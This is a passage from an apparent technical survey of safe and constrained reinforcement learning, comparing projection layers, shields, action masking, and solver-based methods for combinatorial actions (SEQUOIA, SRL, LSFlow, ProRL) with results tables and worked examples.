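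However, the guarantee holds only if the simulation matches reality. It assumes known, deterministic equations of motion that are linear in the commands, and a controller that acts often enough to keep the robot safe between checks. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations, and they leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images and tests on real robots for future work.

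PS2-RL was tested on two simulated tasks in which the robot is asked to follow a path designed to break the safety limits. In lane keeping, which has three state variables, the path swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of it. In the other, a drone with ten state variables for its position, velocity and orientation is given a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the ceiling.

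The next table shows the average distance from the path and the share of safe episodes across ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. SAC is a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Model predictive shielding switches to a backup controller when the agent's action would leave no way to recover.

| Method | Lane error (m) | Lane, safe episodes | Drone error (m) | Drone, safe episodes |
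|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| Barrier function filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

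With the learned backup policy, PS2-RL had the lowest error among the methods that were always safe. It followed the path more closely than with the hand-designed backup because it could go nearer to the limits. For the drone, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states and the hand-designed one from 60%. SAC with a high penalty was also safe in all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes, but it has no safety guarantee, and its error was about twice as large.

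When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer from the main policy after training, none of the drone's episodes were safe. When they instead added the layer to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger. The layer therefore provides the safety, and training through it improves tracking.

The drone's backup policy took 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and its main policy took 12.75 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.82 milliseconds after a wall was added on each side, and every episode with the walls was still safe. Zhu and colleagues certified systems with more state variables, but a drone flying a full loop is arguably harder to control.

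### Assumptions, guarantees and lost reward

The three approaches differ most in what the designer must know in advance:

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost limit | A cost signal and a budget | At best, average cost near the budget; nothing for a single run | Sometimes little, but return can collapse under a tighter limit |
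| Shield | A correct model of the possible transitions, with probabilities if some risk is acceptable | No bad state, or a limited probability of one | More when useful actions are risky |
| Projection layer with a backup policy | Known equations of motion and a small verified region | Every constraint holds at every step | More when the backup policy can recover from fewer states |

The losses in reward are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different tasks. Yun and colleagues directly compared average-cost methods with a projection layer, and the layer did better overall. But the layer used the equations of motion, while SAC-Lagrangian and CPO learned from experience alone.

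Some researchers are trying to build shields without a model. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate from recorded transitions which states and actions will probably keep the agent safe for a fixed number of steps. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in features the designer already knows. For any region fixed in advance, their estimate is conservative with a chosen level of confidence. But the algorithm has to search for a suitable region and update it as new data arrives. The proof doesn't cover using the same data for the search and the safety check, so the complete shield has no formal guarantee without a further check.

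## Combinatorial constraints on actions

A projection layer can move a motor command to the nearest allowed value. But some actions have many parts that must satisfy constraints jointly, such as a delivery route, a matching of health workers to patients or a set of people to test for an infection. For example, a stop that fits into one route can make another too long.

*Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Kong, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents a combinatorial action as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each part the agent selects. The set of feasible actions soon becomes too large to list. In one of the paper's examples, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 people from a pool of 50. A network with one output per action and 64 units in its last hidden layer would need about 136 million weights for the output layer alone, and the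 agent would never try most of the actions during training.

### Masking a short list of actions

When there are a few dozen actions, a designer can use a mask, which sets the probability of every infeasible action to zero and rescales the others. Suppose a network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first is infeasible, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. Building the mask requires checking every action at every step, which is easy for 40 actions but not for two million.

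A designer could also leave the infeasible actions in and let the agent learn that they have no effect. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) shows that this can teach the agent to avoid an action even where it needs that action. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a corridor to a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so each training update there lowers its probability. The network uses the same weights in every state, so the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

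They prove that if there are n actions, equally likely at the start, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most:

e^(−K) / n

K is the sum of the effects of all the updates so far. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 2.3% and is at most 0.016% once K reaches 5. The proof assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed and are similar for the staircase and the corridor. Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random stops the probability from falling to zero, but doesn't prevent the decline.

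The same thing happened in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the agent gathers resources and explores a dungeon. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for over 100 million. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50% and 100%. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, so the final scores differed less. For the largest network, the average return was 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without.

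An agent trained with masks can perform badly if they aren't available when it is used. Removing the mask after training cut the return from 45.6 to −0.9, because the network had not had to learn which actions were feasible. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the mask as well, giving more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour more. With predicted masks, the return was 43.2, no better than the 43.9 of an agent that had trained without masks and didn't need them.

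### Learning the mask from rules

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with cases where the designer knows the rules but the agent sees only raw data. In one task, the agent fills in a Sudoku grid from an image of handwritten digits. The rules say that a cell can't hold two numbers and that the agent can't place a number already in the same row or column. To apply them, the agent has to work out which digits are in the image. Their method has four steps:

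1. A neural network reads the image and gives a probability to each possible description of the grid. A logical circuit built from the rules gives impossible descriptions a probability of zero.
2. The method picks the most likely description.
3. It checks each action against this description and masks those that break a rule.
4. After each move, the agent learns only whether the move broke a rule. The network uses this label to improve its reading of later images.

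Nobody has to label the digits. The rules also let the agent learn more from each mistake. After training on a single forbidden move, the method lowered the probabilities of four related moves, while a Lagrangian method lowered only the probability of the forbidden move.

On the 5-by-5 image version, which has 125 actions, 2.5% of training episodes with the learned mask included a violation, compared with 100% for ordinary PPO. Across all 16 tasks, which also included graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. The learned mask gives no hard guarantee because the network can identify the state incorrectly. The mask also still checks actions one at a time from a list.

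### SEQUOIA: searching for the action with the highest Q-value

One way to avoid listing every possible action is to build a structured action part by part and mask any part that no longer fits. But an early choice can rule out better combinations, and for some structures there is no simple way to mask invalid parts. For instance, a route that has to return to its starting point may seem feasible until the last few stops.

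*Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits* (Xu, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEQUOIA, a method that chooses all parts of an action at once. SEQUOIA trains a Q-network to predict the expected return from the state and a complete action. A MILP solver then searches for the feasible action with the highest predicted return.

To do this, the solver needs the network in the form of linear constraints. For each ReLU unit, with u as the weighted sum of its inputs, the MILP uses:

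u = x − r, with x ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0

A binary variable forces either x or r to be zero. If u is 3, then x = 3 and r = 0. If u is −2, then x = 0 and r = 2. In both cases, x is the unit's output. The designer adds the constraints on the action, such as a limit on route length, and the solver maximises the network's final output.

The main computational burden is the number of MILPs to solve, because Q-learning needs the best next action for every example in every training batch. Training for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, with a batch of 32 at each step, requires solving 640,000 MILPs. Xu and colleagues reduce this number by first training the network to predict immediate rewards, which needs no solver, and by storing solutions for reuse. For routing problems, they drop the route constraints during training and keep only the limit on the number of patients, which cuts the largest problem from 14,740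 variables to 100.

SEQUOIA was tested on four simulated health programmes in which patients' conditions change over time whether or not anyone visits them. Depending on the programme, the agent had to choose a combination of public health campaigns, match workers to patients with compatible time slots, assign patients to workers with limited capacity, or plan a route. The baselines included a solver that maximised the next step's reward and a method that picked the best of 100 random actions. SEQUOIA beat existing methods by 24.8% on average. A method that built the action part by part with the same kind of Q-network came closest to SEQUOIA on the capacity problem, where it did 12.1% worse.

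The simulated patients were designed so that maximising the next reward wouldn't be the best strategy, which favours methods that plan ahead. SEQUOIA also used the known transition probabilities to calculate expected rewards during training.

Training took 25.5 minutes with 20 patients and 475.2 minutes with 100. The network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and widening them to 128 made training take about ten times as long. The solver also doesn't always find the best action in the time available. On the capacity problem, a faster approximate method found significantly better actions in the same time.

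### Structured reinforcement learning: scoring the parts

The solver's task is much easier if the network gives each part a score and the solver only has to maximise the total. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025) uses this design. For example, if the network gives three items scores of 3, 1 and 2, and the agent may select two, the solver selects the first and third, for a total of 5. If a new rule forbids that pair, the solver selects the first and second, for a total of 4, and the network doesn't have to change.

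The difficulty is training the network. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.9 changes nothing, but raising it to 2.1 changes the selection, so there is no useful gradient. Structured reinforcement learning (SRL) gets around this as follows:

1. Add random noise to the scores several times and solve the problem each time. This produces a set of feasible candidate actions.
2. Use a second network, the critic, to estimate each candidate's Q-value.
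3. Average the candidates, with more weight on those with higher Q-values. This average is the target.
4. Change the scores so that the solver's average choice under noise moves closer to the target.

The last step uses a Fenchel-Young loss, which is smooth and convex in the scores even though the solver's output changes discontinuously with them. The gradient of the loss is the solver's average output under noise minus the target.

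In the example, suppose that with noise the solver selects the first and third items 80% of the time and the first and second 20% of the time. Its average choice is (1, 0.2, 0.8). If the critic gives the pair of first and second items three-quarters of the weight, the target is (1, 0.75, 0.25). The gradient is then (0, −0.55, 0.55). Subtracting it from the scores gives 3, 1.55 and 1.45, so the solver now selects the first and second items. The target isn't a possible action, because items can't be partly selected, but the agent never has to carry it out.

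Hoppe and colleagues compared SRL with PPO and with imitation of an expert. All three methods used the same kind of scoring network and solver, so the comparison is mainly between training methods. On three problems with a single decision, SRL matched imitation and beat PPO by up to 54%. The next table shows SRL's advantage on three problems with many decisions.

| Problem | Gain over imitation | Gain over PPO | Training time: SRL | Imitation | PPO |
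|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling vehicles as requests arrive | about equal | 16% | 31 min | 12 min | 3 min |
| Choosing products to offer | 8% | 77% | 31 min | 3 min | 5 min |
| Planning paths to a moving target | 78% | 92% | 34 min | 11 min | 10 min |

On the path problem, SRL also did 79% better than the expert, which was supposed to be the best policy possible without knowledge of the future. The expert was evidently not optimal there, which made imitation look worse than it would have with a stronger expert.

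SRL is slower because it calls the solver up to 61 times per update, compared with 20 times for imitation and twice for PPO. The extra time would matter more for problems that take the solver longer.

### LSFlow: sampling the scores at random

After training, SRL always makes the same choice in the same state, and during training it explores only by adding noise to one set of scores. LSFlow, by Kong and colleagues, instead learns a probability distribution over scores. The agent samples a set of scores and the solver turns it into a feasible action, so the policy can try two very different routes if they are equally good.

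The solver in LSFlow minimises costs, so scores of 3, 1 and 2 become costs of −3, −1 and −2. Doubling all the costs wouldn't change which action the solver selects, so only their proportions matter. LSFlow therefore scales every cost vector to length 1, which here gives about −0.80, −0.27 and −0.53, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. A neural network called a flow moves a random point on the sphere in small steps to a new point, which gives the costs. Kong and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution over the sphere can produce any stochastic policy over the feasible actions.

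To improve the policy, LSFlow draws many lists of costs, gives more weight to those with higher Q-values, and retrains the flow to produce them more often. Its critic estimates the Q-value directly from the costs, so these updates need no solver. On the scheduling task, one update took under a second, compared with about six minutes for a critic that needed the selected action. The solver runs only once per environment step during training.

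The critic has to learn a function with sudden jumps, because a tiny change in the costs can change the selection. LSFlow smooths these jumps by averaging over nearby costs. A moderate amount of smoothing worked best, because too little made training unstable and too much made the critic blur the differences between good and bad actions.

Kong and colleagues tested LSFlow on versions of Xu and colleagues' four tasks with 40 patients. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes.

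| Method | Scheduling | Routing | Assignment | Intervention | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 random actions | 16.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 0.5 h |
| SEQUOIA | 24.0 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 9.1 h |
| SRL | 24.5 | 25.3 | 28.5 | 13.4 | 22.9 | 3.9 h |
| LSFlow | 28.9 | 28.5 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 1.3 h |

LSFlow's average is 20.6% higher than SRL's, but SRL wasn't the strongest baseline on every task. Against the best baseline for each task, LSFlow's lead was between 9% and 18%. On larger scheduling problems, its lead over SRL was about 20% with 100 patients and 7% with 1,000.

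Kong and colleagues credit the gains to the random policy, which can explore more widely. But LSFlow also differs from SRL in its critic and training method, and none of their experiments changed only the randomness.

They also simulated testing for sexually transmitted infections on real contact networks of about 100 people each. At each step, the agent chose up to five people to test. In each separate group of contacts, it had to begin with a fixed person and could then test only contacts of people already tested. LSFlow found cases faster than SRL for chlamydia and gonorrhoea and about equally fast for HIV. For syphilis, it was ahead only in the early stages. These results are averages over only ten episodes per network. They couldn't include SEQUOIA because its solver doesn't support the type of network they used to represent the contacts.

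### Feasible now, but perhaps not later

All three solver-based methods guarantee that every action satisfies the constraints given to the solver. This holds even for an untrained network, because bad scores can only lead the solver to choose a worse feasible action. The solver also doesn't have to find the best action, only a feasible one. But the guarantee covers only the current step, and only the constraints that someone has written down correctly.

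Han and colleagues' Sudoku task can illustrate the problem. In a 3-by-3 grid, suppose the agent writes 1 and 2 in the first two cells of the top row and 3 in the last cell of the middle row. Each move is legal, so a perfect mask would have allowed all three. Yet nothing can now go in the last cell of the top row, since 1 and 2 are already in its row and 3 is in its column.

The solver-based methods need at least one feasible action in every state. In tasks such as choosing interventions within a budget, selecting nothing is always allowed, so the agent can't get stuck. In other tasks, the designer would have to add a constraint that rules out actions leading to dead ends, as shields do. Enforcing this constraint can be as hard as solving the original problem. In Sudoku, for example, it means checking before each move that the rest of the grid can still be completed.

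A feasible action can still be a poor choice in the long run. Xu and colleagues give an example with two patients, only one of whom can be visited at each step. A policy that looks one step ahead always visits the first patient because the benefit is immediate. The best policy keeps visiting the second, whose larger reward comes later. Both policies are feasible at every step, but the difference in reward can be arbitrarily large. SEQUOIA, SRL and LSFlow all use Q-values to account for later rewards, but these are learned estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

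### Can people read these policies?

The scores in SRL are easier to inspect than the inner workings of a network, because each belongs to a recognisable part, such as a patient or a road. But the scores don't fully explain a choice, because it also depends on the constraints. For example, when a rule forbids the pair of first and third items, the solver picks the second item even though the third has a higher score. The network that produces the scores also remains opaque. LSFlow's scores vary at random from one decision to the next, and SEQUOIA doesn't score the parts separately.

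In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) replace the network with a short program. They study job shop scheduling, where each job is a series of operations that must run on particular machines in a fixed order, and each machine can run only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

Factories often use simple dispatching rules to decide which job goes next, such as "take the job with the shortest next operation". Hu and colleagues' method, ProRL, learns a program that chooses among five such rules as conditions change. Because each rule only picks from operations that are ready to run, the schedule stays feasible without a separate solver. One of the programs, in simpler notation, is:

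```
if (1.00 + 0.79*load_spread - 0.84*free_machines
    + 1.20*ready_operations - 0.84*job_spread
    - 1.84*time_spread) > 0:
    take the job with the most work left
elif (-1.11 - 0.24*load_spread + 1.66*free_machines
      + 1.35*ready_operations - 1.98*job_spread
      + 1.46*time_spread) > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations left
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
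```

The three "spread" features measure how much the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining work and the operations' lengths vary. The other two are the share of machines that are free and the share of operations that are ready. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program takes the job with the most work left. If time_spread rises to 0.9 because the operations' lengths vary more, the first sum falls to −0.501 and the second is 0.599, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations left.

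Like some of the earlier program searches, ProRL randomly changes the program's structure and tunes the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, so it needs no oracle. The table shows how much longer its schedules took than the best known ones on a standard set of problems. PPO uses a neural network to choose among the same five rules. The sampling network generates many complete schedules and keeps the best, while the retrained network keeps learning from the candidate schedules it samples. CP-SAT is a conventional solver that ran for up to an hour.

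| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO | Sampling network | Retrained network | ProRL | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 12.7% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL did much better than PPO with the same rules, and on the largest problems it beat every other method in the table. The largest problems seem to be easier for dispatching rules in general, since even the best single rule was within 8% of the best known schedules. On most smaller problems, the best neural schedulers did better than ProRL, and CP-SAT was far ahead.

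The comparison with neural schedulers is also limited because ProRL trained a new program for each problem, using 10,000 practice schedules and about 22 minutes. With 100 practice schedules, which took about 50 seconds, its schedules for the largest problems were still within 4.2% of the best known. But these results don't show whether a program learned on one problem would work on another, as a factory would need if its orders changed daily.

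A manager could follow each of the program's decisions with a calculator, and all its inputs have names. It is harder to see why a particular mixture of rules leads to a short schedule, or what a weight of −1.98 on job_spread means in practice. Hu and colleagues limit the programs to a depth of four to keep them readable, but leave a study with human readers to future work. Their example of "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions that shows the three rules in separate clusters, which doesn't prove anything about the program or its schedules.
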